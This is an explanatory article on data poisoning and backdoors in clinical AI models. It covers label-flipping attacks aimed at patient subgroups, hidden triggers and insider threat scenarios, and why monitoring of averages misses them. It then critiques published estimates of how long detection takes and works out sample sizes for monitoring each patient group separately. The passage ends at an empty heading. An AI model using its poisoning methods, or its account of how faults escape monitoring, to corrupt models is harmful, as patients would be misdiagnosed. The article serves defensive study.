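# Detecting Subgroup-Targeted Failures in Clinical AI Through Outcome Monitoring

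## How a poisoned model can fail one group of patients, and how outcomes might reveal it

Clinical AI models learn from past patients' records and images to make estimates about new patients, such as whether a chest scan shows a tumour. Anyone who can corrupt the training data can corrupt the model, and may be able to confine most of the damage to one group of patients. Hospitals might discover such a fault through outcome monitoring, which compares a deployed model's outputs with what later happened to the patients.

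Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) open *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* with a hypothetical case. A radiology model used across a hospital network begins to miss early lung cancers, more often in certain demographic groups, because an insider slipped about 250 corrupted images into a training set of a million (0.025 per cent) during routine data contributions. The errors resemble health disparities that doctors already know about, so nobody raises an alarm until a retrospective epidemiological review finds the fault years later. A preprint of the same analysis, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), puts the time to detection at three years and the number of patients with delayed diagnoses in the hundreds. The time to detection is an expert projection.

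### What the attacker changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Abtahi and colleagues consider attackers with ordinary access, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI, that researchers who collect original datasets may be best placed to poison models, because many later models build on their work. Crude poisoning makes a model worse for everybody, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that ordinary performance figures usually expose it. A subgroup-targeted failure is harder to notice because it raises the error rate for one subgroup, meaning any set of patients who share some feature, and leaves the rest almost unaffected.

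Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, produced such failures using 26,684 chest X-rays labeled for signs of pneumonia. For one group at a time, they changed some or all of the "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" before training, leaving the test labels unchanged. A model trained on corrupted children's labels learns to read the same shadows as disease in adults but not in children. It needs no age field, since neural networks can infer age and sex from the image. When the researchers targeted women, results for men held up, and vice versa, but an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also worsened results for those aged 40 to 60. The experiment in *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) is closer to the opening case because the researchers flipped lung cancer labels for only one sex.

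The damage shows up in the model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags. The false-negative rate is the share of those patients whom it wrongly clears. Calculating either rate requires ground truth, the patient's actual condition as established by biopsy, follow-up or another trusted source.

The attacks that Kulkarni and colleagues call "undetectable" did not show up in overall performance, but the researchers did detect them by calculating each group's false-negative rate against clean labels. To repeat this check on a live model, a hospital needs to know each patient's group and true diagnosis, both of which the researchers already had.

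### Recorded attributes and hidden triggers

Patient records normally include age and sex, so a hospital can sort its results by either one. Monitoring outcomes separately for each patient group is called stratified monitoring. If a fault is tied to a recorded attribute, stratified monitoring will show a higher error rate in one group than in the others.

A backdoor, by contrast, is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. NIST traces the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels; the trained classifier then misread any image with the patch. In a hospital, the trigger might be a faint pattern in the pixels or a mark left by one make of scanner. The patient record has no field for it. Patients whose scans contain the trigger may be of any age and either sex,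 so the extra misses are spread thinly across every group and no group's miss rate stands out. Stratified monitoring can detect a backdoor only indirectly, if the trigger happens to be more common in a group that the hospital tracks.

Poisoning can make a model fail without a trigger, on a group that no recorded feature defines. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) chose target groups either by matching recorded features or by using a neural network to sort the data into clusters of similar examples. On a standard set of small photographs, 126 added training points were enough to produce a 74 per cent error rate in one cluster, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. A medical equivalent might be patients of a certain build whose scans share some quirk of positioning, a group that a monitoring team would have no reason to check.

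The opening case conflates these two kinds of fault. The experiments behind the figure of 250 images mostly measured how often a model with a backdoor misbehaves when the trigger is present. For attacks on a whole subpopulation, NIST describes the number of poisoned samples as small but proportional to the subpopulation's size, so a fault that covered an entire ethnic group in a million-image dataset might well take more than 250 images. The case is more plausible if the insider used a trigger correlated with group membership. How clearly the fault showed up in stratified monitoring would then depend on the strength of that correlation.

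### Why the average stays normal

Overall sensitivity is an average weighted by each group's share of the patients who have the disease. If a group accounts for one in twenty cancers, a model that missed every cancer in that group would lower overall sensitivity by at most five percentage points. A partial failure would lower it by less, which is easy to miss among ordinary month-to-month fluctuations. Young adults, for example, can fill many appointments but have little effect on overall sensitivity because they account for very few of the cancers.

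Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, hides even more because most patients are healthy. In a screening programme where seven people in a thousand have cancer, a model that called every scan normal would be 99.3 per cent accurate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that averages can mask decline in particular subgroups, and *TRIAGE* gives the same warning about models whose aggregate figures look stable.

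Breaking down outcomes by one attribute at a time may not be enough, because the results by sex and the results by age can both look acceptable while older women alone do badly. Kulkarni and colleagues got 17 groups from these two attributes by counting two sexes, five age bands and their ten combinations.

### Three ways of watching outcomes

The simplest arrangement is a periodic audit, in which someone recomputes the model's performance at set intervals for each group of patients it has served. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes an equity audit this way. A fault that appears between audits goes unnoticed at least until the next one. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the films that a model has passed as normal. This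 provides ground truth within days, without waiting for patients' outcomes, but it covers only abnormalities that a radiologist can see on the film, and a random selection will contain few missed cancers from any small group.

Continuous stratified monitoring updates each group's error rate as ground truth comes in and raises an alarm when a rate crosses a preset limit. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* gives the example of a hospital using a chest X-ray model, which tracks false negatives, diagnostic delays and how often doctors override the model, by patient group and by device. A single severe event or a cluster of similar ones starts a formal safety review.

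Dolin and colleagues would base the alarm on a statistical test of whether performance has dropped since before deployment by more than the hospital will tolerate. The test is better suited to detecting drift, the change caused by new patients, equipment or practices without an attacker, than poisoning. A model poisoned before release is faulty from its first day, so the test can't reveal a drop if the baseline for the affected group came from data with the same corrupted labels, or if nobody computed one. The hospital would have to compare the model's performance on that group with its performance on other patients, or with a fixed minimum.

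A longitudinal study follows patients for years and counts the disease that surfaces later. The Swedish MASAI trial of mammography screening gives an idea of the scale. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,915 eligible women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Cancers found at screening could be counted quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim rates of 6.1 per thousand with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 participants.

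Missed cancers took longer to measure because researchers look for them among interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next appointment. Most Swedish women wait a year and a half to two years between appointments. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without, published in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026.

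The trial took almost five years from first enrolment to reach that answer, but unlike routine monitoring it had a control arm, which showed how many cancers would have been missed anyway. But its headline result is an average across all the women in the trial. The published rates imply fewer than a hundred interval cancers in each arm, so a group that accounted for a tenth of them would have had eight or nine per arm, too few to reveal anything short of a gross failure.

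### From harm to discovery

Whichever method a hospital uses, a chain of seven steps separates the first harmed patient from the discovery of a poisoned model.

Monitoring can reveal a model's error only after the outcome occurs. The time between the error and the event that reveals it, the outcome lag, varies greatly by task. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff typically knew within one to three days whether a deteriorating patient had gone to intensive care, within two weeks whether a patient had sepsis, and within two to eight weeks what a specialist clinic's final diagnosis was. If a model misses an early lung cancer, the error stays hidden until the cancer grows enough to cause symptoms or another scan catches it. False alarms come to light sooner because a positive result leads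 to more tests, which a clear result usually doesn't.

Someone then has to record the outcome where the monitoring team can find it, and by then the patient may be at another hospital. Kopanitsa points out that once a model guides care, later outcomes partly reflect its guidance. With a missed cancer, this makes the model look more accurate than it is. The model labels the scan clear, nobody orders a biopsy, and a naive database counts the patient as correctly cleared until symptoms appear.

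Next, the team has to link the outcome to what the model produced at the time, which requires the stored output, the model version and preferably the scan. Screening programmes can do this. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* used record linkage to find women with a pathology-confirmed cancer within two years of a negative mammogram. Even a good link does not prove an error, because some cancers were invisible or absent at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms taken before 119 interval cancers were diagnosed. They judged 37 of the cancers potentially missed and found nothing abnormal in the mammograms for the other 82. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers classed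 8 of 46 as false negatives and 19 as true negatives, and found faint signs of varying significance in the rest. A raw count of later cancers therefore includes both the model's misses and cancers that no reader could have caught.

Sorting by group comes fourth, and it fails when the attribute isn't recorded or the group is missing from the data. Kulkarni and colleagues' attack on patients under 20 was clear in the original test set but did not show up in two outside datasets, which contained no children.

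The group's excess of errors must also be larger than chance would likely produce. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few of them. A hospital monitoring a small group has the same problem every month, though it can calculate how many cases it needs. If it monitors many groups at once, some will look bad by chance. When a group is too small to judge, *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* recommends that the hospital record a gap in the evidence rather than infer that the model is safe.

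A statistical signal helps only if somebody investigates it. The opening case is most plausible at this step, because doctors who already expect worse results in a group would see a worse result as confirmation. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the poisoning might also be discovered if triggered cases happen to cluster and prompt questions, or if an insider talks.

The last step is tracing the failure to its cause. Biased historical data, a new scanner or a change in referral patterns can all produce the same gap between groups as an attack, so a hospital cannot identify the cause from outcome figures alone. It can still restrict or switch off the model as soon as it knows that the model is failing a group of patients, even if it never learns that someone tampered with the data. Detection delay is the time from a faulty model's first use to the recognition that it is faulty, so it ends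 before the cause is traced.

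## Expert estimates of detection delay for different attacks

People now cite 6 to 12 months as the time it would take to discover a poisoned clinical model. The estimate comes from a threat analysis by Abtahi and colleagues, who also devised the hypothetical lung cancer case. They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, invented eight attack scenarios and estimated how long each attack would go unnoticed. They posted a preprint in November 2025 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026.

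### Eight hypothetical attacks

The table below gives the estimates. One scenario involves federated learning, in which several hospitals train a single model without pooling their patients' records. Another involves a foundation model, a general model that buyers adapt to their own tasks.

| Target and attack | Estimated delay | Authors' reason | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Radiology model.** An insider corrupts the images that a hospital uses to retrain a pneumonia model, which then misses the disease in certain demographic groups. | 6 to 12 months | The trigger's effects blend in with routine retraining | Medium |
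| **Clinical language model.** An insider gives biased feedback during training, and the model learns to favour certain drugs. | 6 to 12 months | The bias looks like ordinary clinical variation | Medium |
| **Scheduling agent.** An insider feeds false feedback to a program that books operating rooms, which then favours certain providers. | 3 to 6 months | Bias is hard to tell from efficient scheduling | Medium |
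| **Federated pathology model.** One participating hospital corrupts its contribution, and the shared model misclassifies rare cancers everywhere. | Over 1 year | Distributed trust obscures the source | Medium |
| **Fabricated patient visits.** People posing as patients give scripted histories, which enter the records that later models learn from. | Over 1 year, or never | Privacy law protects the records, which look legitimate | Low |
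| **Transplant allocation.** An insider alters past records so that a model favours certain transplant centres or patient groups. | 3 to 5 years | Small populations, late outcomes and ethical barriers to testing | Low |
| **Crisis triage.** An insider alters records of a past crisis so that a model gives certain groups lower priority for intensive care in the next one. | Over 1 year | A crisis prevents auditing, which leaves only retrospective review | Low |
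| **Vendor's foundation model.** Someone corrupts a medical model at the company that makes it, and the hospitals that adapt it inherit the fault. | Over 1 year | Hospitals trust the vendor, the impact is scattered and attribution is impossible | Medium |

Abtahi and colleagues added the confidence ratings for the journal version. None of the eight scenarios has a high rating, which would require direct support from empirical studies relevant to healthcare. A medium rating means support from similar studies in related fields, and a low rating means extrapolation with significant uncertainty. Each rating applies to the whole scenario, so a medium rating can reflect good evidence that an attack would work but none about how long it would last. Abtahi and colleagues list two general papers on planting backdoors in neural networks and an analysis of workflow as the basis for the radiology scenario.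 They describe the basis for the transplant scenario as "extrapolated; unvalidated".

Only some of these attacks are subgroup-targeted failures. The radiology, transplant and triage attacks can all harm chosen groups of patients, while the scheduling attack benefits some providers or facilities at the expense of others. The scheduling attack has the shortest estimated detection delay, at 3 to 6 months, but that estimate is a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice missed diagnoses in one group of patients.

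### How the researchers arrived at the figures

The delay estimates do not come from the 41 security studies, which measured whether attacks worked. For each type of model, Abtahi and colleagues' summary of these studies lists the number of poisoned samples, success rate, dataset size and laboratory conditions, but no times. These experiments have no detection delay to measure because nobody uses the models on patients, so there are no patient outcomes to monitor.

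The preprint is unclear about whether its detection delays were observed or estimated. In its opening case, Abtahi and colleagues place the three-year delay at the extreme end of a range "observed across different attack types". But in a footnote to the crisis triage scenario, they describe the delays as modelled and inferred from studies of post-deployment monitoring, with "no direct measurement available". They don't name those studies, and neither version's main text contains a model or calculation that produces a number of months. The footnote covers only the triage estimate, but they give no measurements for the other seven either.

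The journal version drops both the word "observed" and the footnote. It explains that the time frames come from expert judgment, informed by the evidence on attack success, and are presented "to inform defensive planning, not as empirical findings". This is a fairer description. It also means that only judgment connects a success rate in a laboratory to a number of months in a hospital. The paper says that the estimates take into account the characteristics of hospital infrastructure and the constraints of privacy law, but it does not explain how either translates into time.

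The judgment appears to be the authors' own. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Abtahi did the formal analysis and the other three authors did the case analysis. They describe no outside panel and no procedure for collecting and combining separate estimates. A formal elicitation would have asked several experts independently, and the spread of their answers would have given readers some idea of the uncertainty. Abtahi and colleagues attach no probability to "6 to 12 months", so it could be a range they are nearly sure of or simply their best guess.

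All eight delays are the same in the preprint and in the version that the journal accepted 25 days after submission. The abstract uses the word "estimate" for the delays, but a later summary in the same article keeps some of the old wording, with the figure of 6 to 12 months in a sentence that begins "Empirical findings demonstrate".

### Figures that disagree

In their abstract, Abtahi and colleagues give 6 to 12 months as the usual delay and allow that some settings could take years. Only two of their eight scenarios have an estimate of 6 to 12 months, while five have estimates of more than a year. In their conclusion they put the delay at "often 12-24+ months", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

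A third range, 6 to 24 months, means different things in the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, it is how long after deployment it often takes to accumulate enough cases for an epidemiological analysis to reveal a disparity. The journal version condenses the passage and applies the range to discovery by any route, including a chance cluster of cases or an insider who talks. This broader claim is harder to support, because there is no obvious reason why an insider would take 6 to 24 months to talk. The range is consistent with the estimate of 6 to 12 months, but the two figures shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

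The researchers also projected the harm that attacks might do, assuming detection within 12 to 24 months. They call their assumptions conservative, meaning that the projections should understate the harm if anything. The assumed delay does understate it in the transplant scenario, where they estimate that detection would take 3 to 5 years. But the assumed delay is twice their estimate for the radiology and language models, so it overstates the harm there by exposing roughly twice as many patients.

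The estimates conflict most clearly for the lung cancer case and the radiology scenario. Both involve an insider, about 250 corrupted images in a million, and a model that misses disease in a demographic group. In the preprint, discovery takes three years in the lung cancer case and 6 to 12 months in the radiology scenario. Abtahi and colleagues attribute the three-year delay to attacks on demographic groups being particularly hard to detect without long-term outcome studies, but the pneumonia attack in the radiology scenario also targets demographic groups.

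Outcome lag is probably a better explanation, because a patient with untreated pneumonia usually gets worse and comes back within days. If lag explains the difference, both figures could be reasonable, but neither would apply to clinical AI in general. In particular, the estimate of 6 to 12 months would not be suitable for a cancer screening model.

The triage estimates also differ, with more than a year in the table and 6 to 12 months in the text. The shorter figure runs from the end of the crisis. If the longer one runs from the model's first use, a crisis of several months could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't specify that starting point. The starting point is also unclear for the fabricated visits. False histories might sit in the records for a year or more before any model learns from them, so a delay counted from the first false visit would be much longer than one counted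 from the first faulty prediction.

### Why the longest estimates are long

Abtahi and colleagues give their most detailed argument for the transplant estimate. Surgeons in the United States perform about 40,000 transplants a year, which leaves few cases per patient group at each transplant centre. They expect analysts to discover an attack by comparing each group's actual and expected survival, but survival takes years to observe. Current oversight focuses on how many organs are used and on aggregate outcomes. Nobody could confirm a suspicion by experiment, because that would mean deliberately giving organs to the wrong patients. By the time a disparity became statistically significant, hundreds of patients might have missed their best match.

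They cite as a precedent a race-based formula for kidney function, which for decades delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. The formula explicitly adjusted for race, so its decades of use are better evidence of how slowly medicine corrects a visible problem than of how long a hidden one takes to find.

If a model favours certain groups, the bias should appear first in who receives organs, which the transplant network records immediately. Abtahi and colleagues point out in their preprint that allocation combines medical urgency, tissue matching, distance, waiting time and clinical judgment, so a skewed pattern could easily pass as reasonable decision-making. The estimate of 3 to 5 years therefore depends on how well an analyst could adjust for those factors. With good adjustment, the allocation records might reveal the bias long before the survival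 figures did.

In crisis triage, outcomes arrive quickly because patients who need a ventilator and don't get one usually die or recover within weeks. Abtahi and colleagues expect that no one will have time to examine those outcomes. They also expect hospitals to blame bad results on difficult decisions in extreme circumstances, and they note that triage is subjective enough to make malicious bias look like medical judgment. Their estimate is therefore largely a prediction about staffing and attention. The delay could be much shorter at a hospital that arranged in advance for someone to count deaths by patient group during the crisis.

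In the vendor scenario, one corrupted foundation model reaches 50 to 200 institutions. Each sees only its own share of the errors, contracts and legal barriers prevent close inspection of the model, and the vendor has reasons to deny a problem. The SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software before it went out to thousands of customers, is cited as a precedent. It is a good precedent for the method of attack, but no detection delay is taken from it. The scale of the damage could help investigators, because two hundred hospitals that pooled their outcomes would accumulate missed diagnoses far faster than any one of them. The delay would therefore depend on whether anybody pooled the outcomes.

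Some of the stated reasons for the estimates concern who caused a failure more than how long it would take to discover. For the federated pathology model, the stated reason is that it would be difficult to find which hospital corrupted the model. For the foundation model, it is partly that attribution would be impossible. But detection delay ends when a hospital recognises the failure, whether or not anyone has traced the source. The rarity of the cancers would have been a stronger reason for the pathology estimate, because evidence of failure would accumulate slowly.

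### The case for publishing estimates, and its limits

Abtahi said in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that the goal is to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur. According to the university's introduction, the paper does not claim health systems are currently under attack.

Publishing expert estimates is reasonable here because nobody could ethically plant a fault in a live diagnostic model and wait to see how long the staff took to notice. A collection of real incidents, if one existed, would make detection look faster than it is, because it would leave out attacks that nobody ever discovered. The "or never" in the estimate for fabricated visits accounts for such attacks, but it also makes the estimate impossible to refute.

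The estimates are most useful for comparing scenarios and identifying what slows detection. A fault would plausibly go undetected for longer where outcomes arrive late, cases are few, or the errors resemble something doctors already expect. Planners can use these comparisons without believing any particular number of months. For example, if a fault might stay hidden for years, a hospital has good reason to keep each model's outputs and version history for just as long. The paper uses the scenarios to argue for defences, mainly running several different models side by side and investigating where they disagree, and to argue that privacy law discourages the analysis that detection requires.

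The estimates can't show how well stratified monitoring would work. Abtahi and colleagues define their time frames as the point when routine monitoring or epidemiological analysis would likely reveal a suspicious pattern. In the preprint, they recommend performance audits broken down by subgroup, but they don't estimate the delay with such audits in either version. A hospital deciding whether to pay for stratified monitoring would want to compare the delay with and without it, but Abtahi and colleagues only guess at the delay without it.

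The scenarios also don't specify how large the affected group is, how many extra cases the model misses or how many patients it is used on each month, so readers can't check the figures. A radiology model that missed every pneumonia in a fifth of its patients would have the same estimate, 6 to 12 months, as one that missed a few extra cases in a small minority. The projection that thousands of patients could be affected has the same weakness, because that number depends directly on the assumed delay.

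### Repetition and the search for a measured delay

Other publications have repeated the numbers without the caveats. InnoTep's *New publication on security vulnerabilities in healthcare AI*, a news item from the co-authors' research group in Madrid, lists the 6 to 12 months under "Key Findings" without saying that it is a projection. Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, says poisoning attacks "often go undetected for 6 to 12 months" and reprints five of the eight estimates without their confidence ratings. Anyone who finds the figure in several places could easily take it for a well-established result, but all of these versions come from one set of judgments.

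Even researchers close to the original work have overstated it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Abtahi and Seoane, describes a system for deciding whether an updated medical model is safe to release. In a paragraph that cites the threat analysis, it refers to "demonstrated detection delays", although neither paper demonstrates one for poisoning. It acknowledges in the same paragraph that aggregate monitoring may miss an attack on a specific subpopulation, and it leaves tests against realistic poisoning to future work.

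Their closest experiment involved much cruder damage. They added 25,000 corrupted records to a sepsis model's training data, more than half of the resulting total. Sensitivity on a fixed, clean test set fell from 0.82 in the previous version to 0.43 in the retrained one, and the system rejected the update. A subgroup-targeted attack would leave that overall figure almost unchanged. The check also took place before release, so the result doesn't measure how long a failure would go undetected in use.

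Afdideh and colleagues measured how many patients their drift detector needed. Using real data from two hospitals, they tested whether it could detect that a batch of patients came from the second hospital rather than the first. At the preset threshold, it did so in 11 per cent of trials with batches of 200 patients and in all trials with 500 or more, with no false alarms. Dividing the batch size by the rate at which a hospital sees patients would give the detection delay. But the detector compares patients' characteristics, not the model's errors, so it would not flag a model that was poisoned before deployment and served the same kinds of patients as before.

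Other work from 2026 measures different things:

- In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers tested methods for finding backdoors in medical imaging models at three levels of poisoning. Their evaluation compares the accuracy of the detectors, with no patients and no time in use.
- The experiments in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice that a scientific dataset is poisoned. The agents flagged the problem in 6 per cent of 450 runs, and no combination of agent and prompt exceeded 14 per cent. This is a measured detection rate, and a discouraging one, but it isn't a delay and the setting wasn't clinical.
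- The researchers behind *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrowed methods from epidemiology to correct for late reporting of AI incidents. Their data come from media reports, so a failure that nobody has noticed is absent altogether.

By late November 2026, the journal listed 24 works, including *AEGIS*, that cite Abtahi and colleagues. None has a title indicating that it measured detection delay.

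## How many cases, and how much time, detection needs

A hospital can calculate part of the detection delay by supplying the figures the expert scenarios leave out, such as the size of the affected group. The result is close to a best case, because it assumes someone is already counting outcomes for the right group and will act as soon as the numbers are clear.

### Counting cancers instead of patients

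Only patients who have the disease provide information about sensitivity. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the effective sample size for comparing sensitivity between two groups is the number of diseased patients in the smaller group, not the group's total size.

Suppose the model's sensitivity should be p₀ but is p₁ in one group. The hospital takes n patients from that group with confirmed disease and calculates the share that the model flagged. Even if the model works as it should, this share will vary around p₀ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). The hospital therefore sets the alarm threshold some distance below p₀. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes limits of this form for comparing death rates between hospitals.

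If the line is a = 1.645 standard deviations below p₀, a sound model will fall below it 5 per cent of the time. The hospital also wants a good chance of catching a faulty model, which statisticians call the power of the test. For 80 per cent power, p₁ must lie b = 0.842 of its own standard deviations below the line. Putting the two conditions together and solving for n gives:

n = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁) ]²

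The time to detection in years, T, follows from how quickly those patients accumulate:

T = n ÷ (N × d × s × v) + L

Here N is the number of patients the model assesses each year, d is the share of them who have the disease, and s is the subgroup's share of all patients. We assume that the disease is equally common in every group. v is the share of the subgroup's diseased patients whose true condition the hospital verifies, and L is the outcome lag in years.

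In a hypothetical hospital, a model reads 100,000 chest scans a year, 1 per cent of them from people with lung cancer. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, except in a subgroup that makes up 5 per cent of patients, where poisoning has reduced it to 70 per cent. The hospital eventually verifies every cancer, so v is 1. The subgroup has 50 cancers a year and the formula requires about 20, so collecting enough takes five months, plus the lag.

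The same fault lowers overall sensitivity by only one percentage point, from 90 to 89 per cent. Detecting a drop that small takes about 5,700 cancers. There are 1,000 cancers a year overall, compared with 50 in the subgroup, but collecting enough still takes nearly six years. The number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a drop 20 times smaller needs almost 300 times as many cancers. This is the main statistical argument for stratified monitoring.

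The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when the numbers are this small. An exact calculation shows that 25 cancers are needed, with an alarm at six or more misses. Collecting that many cases would take six months.

The assumed cancer rate is realistic for lung screening. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports on 74,202 people from the programme's early sites. The first scan led to a cancer diagnosis in 1.2 per cent of them, and follow-up scans raised the total to 1.6 per cent. The assumed volume is much too high for one hospital. England's whole programme did 528,686 first scans in the six years to March 2025. A hospital that read 10,000 scans a year would see five cancers a year in the subgroup and need four years to reach 20.

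Noticing a gross failure takes far fewer cases than measuring sensitivity precisely. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula for how many diseased patients are needed to measure sensitivity, and divides that number by prevalence to get the total number of patients. A hospital needs about 139 cancers to estimate a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within five percentage points either way. Collecting that many would take 2.8 years in the 5 per cent subgroup. Even the MASAI mammography trial, with more than 100,000 women, produced a fairly uncertain estimate of sensitivity. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a sensitivity with AI of 80.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 76.4 to 84.2.

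### Many groups, small groups and hidden triggers

A hospital rarely knows in advance which group to watch. If it tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level and the model is sound, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Twenty is a realistic number, since Kulkarni and colleagues got 17 groups from age and sex alone.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the groups, so each test may raise a false alarm only 0.25 per cent of the time. In the formula, a rises from 1.645 to 2.807. The subgroup now needs about 38 cancers instead of 20, and nine months instead of five. (The exact calculation gives 48 cancers and almost a year.)

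The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as when a 70-year-old woman counts towards the results for women, over-65s and older women. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods for running many monitors at once that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. A hospital able to investigate a few false alarms would detect failures sooner with these methods.

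Group size affects how long detection takes more than the correction does. If the subgroup is 1 per cent of patients instead of 5, it has ten cancers a year, and collecting 38 takes almost four years. Real subgroups are often this small. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) included 723 cancers among 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) divided mammogram images by race and had 3,693 suspicious or malignant images from African American patients, but only 19 from American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

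A backdoor that affects only part of the subgroup is harder to find. Suppose the trigger is present in half of the subgroup's scans, and sensitivity is 70 per cent with the trigger and 90 per cent without it. The subgroup's overall sensitivity then falls to 80 per cent. Halving the drop from 20 percentage points to 10 raises the number of cancers needed from 38 to about 139, so detection takes nearly three years even in the 5 per cent subgroup.

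The formula can also give the smallest drop that a hospital could reliably detect with the data it has. In the example, after a year of monitoring one group, the smallest detectable drop is about 12 points for the 5 per cent subgroup and almost 30 points for the 1 per cent subgroup. Roy and colleagues found that this limit strongly influenced which gaps their audits detected. Across 15 patient attributes, the number of statistically significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the raw gap in error rates, and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest detectable one. They warn that an audit may find no significant gap either because the groups are equal or because one of them was too small to test. Reporting the smallest detectable drop beside each result would let readers distinguish between these cases.

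### Waiting for missed cancers to surface

The figures so far cover only counting cases. The hospital must also wait for missed cancers to be diagnosed, and the best evidence on how long this takes comes from scans that doctors misread.

Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, studied 2,129 people in Leeds who had a chest X-ray at their GP's request in the year before a lung cancer diagnosis. The X-ray was negative for 376 of them. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 43 days after a positive result and 204 days after a negative one. The 204-day figure is probably too low for missed cancers in general, because the researchers counted only X-rays from the year before diagnosis and so could not record longer delays.

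*Evaluation of Lung Cancer Risk Among Persons Undergoing Screening or Guideline-Concordant Monitoring* followed people screened by CT in the Mississippi Delta and found a longer delay. Among those later diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time from enrolment to diagnosis was 779 days for people whose scans had looked clear or benign and 50 days for people with suspicious scans. The 779 days probably overstates how long a missed cancer takes to be diagnosed, because some of these cancers must have started growing after the scan.

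When people have regular scans, the time it takes to discover a missed cancer depends largely on the interval between scans. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening*, reviewed the previous year's scans of 113 people whose cancers were found at a yearly screening. The reviewing radiologists knew that each person had later been diagnosed with cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to spot. They found the cancer already present on 74 of the scans that the original readers had passed as negative. These misses were discovered about a year later because that was when the next scan took place. The English programme rescans people after two years, so a missed cancer that causes no symptoms could go unnoticed for twice as long.

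The table adds both median lags to the worked example. The last three rows include the correction for monitoring 20 groups.

| What the hospital monitors | Cancers needed | Counting time | With a 204-day lag | With a 779-day lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients together | 5,700 | 5.7 years | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 5 per cent subgroup, chosen in advance | 20 | 5 months | 11 to 12 months | 2.5 years |
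| 5 per cent subgroup, one of 20 | 38 | 9 months | 16 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 per cent subgroup, one of 20 | 38 | 3.8 years | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 5 per cent subgroup, one of 20, trigger in half its scans | 139 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |

A single median doesn't capture how widely the delays vary. In Leeds, a quarter of the cancers with negative X-rays came to light within 105 days, and another quarter took more than 287. A hospital could detect a problem sooner than the table indicates if several misses surfaced early, but would take longer if it waited for nearly all of them to surface. The second row falls within the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimated for a radiology model, but this is largely a coincidence, since their scenario involved pneumonia, which has a much shorter lag.

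Slow reporting can add to the delay. In Germany's national quality assurance scheme, hospitals submit each year's treatment records by the end of the following February, and the agency then compares annual averages with a target. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, report that up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any intervention.

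### What pooling hospitals can and can't shorten

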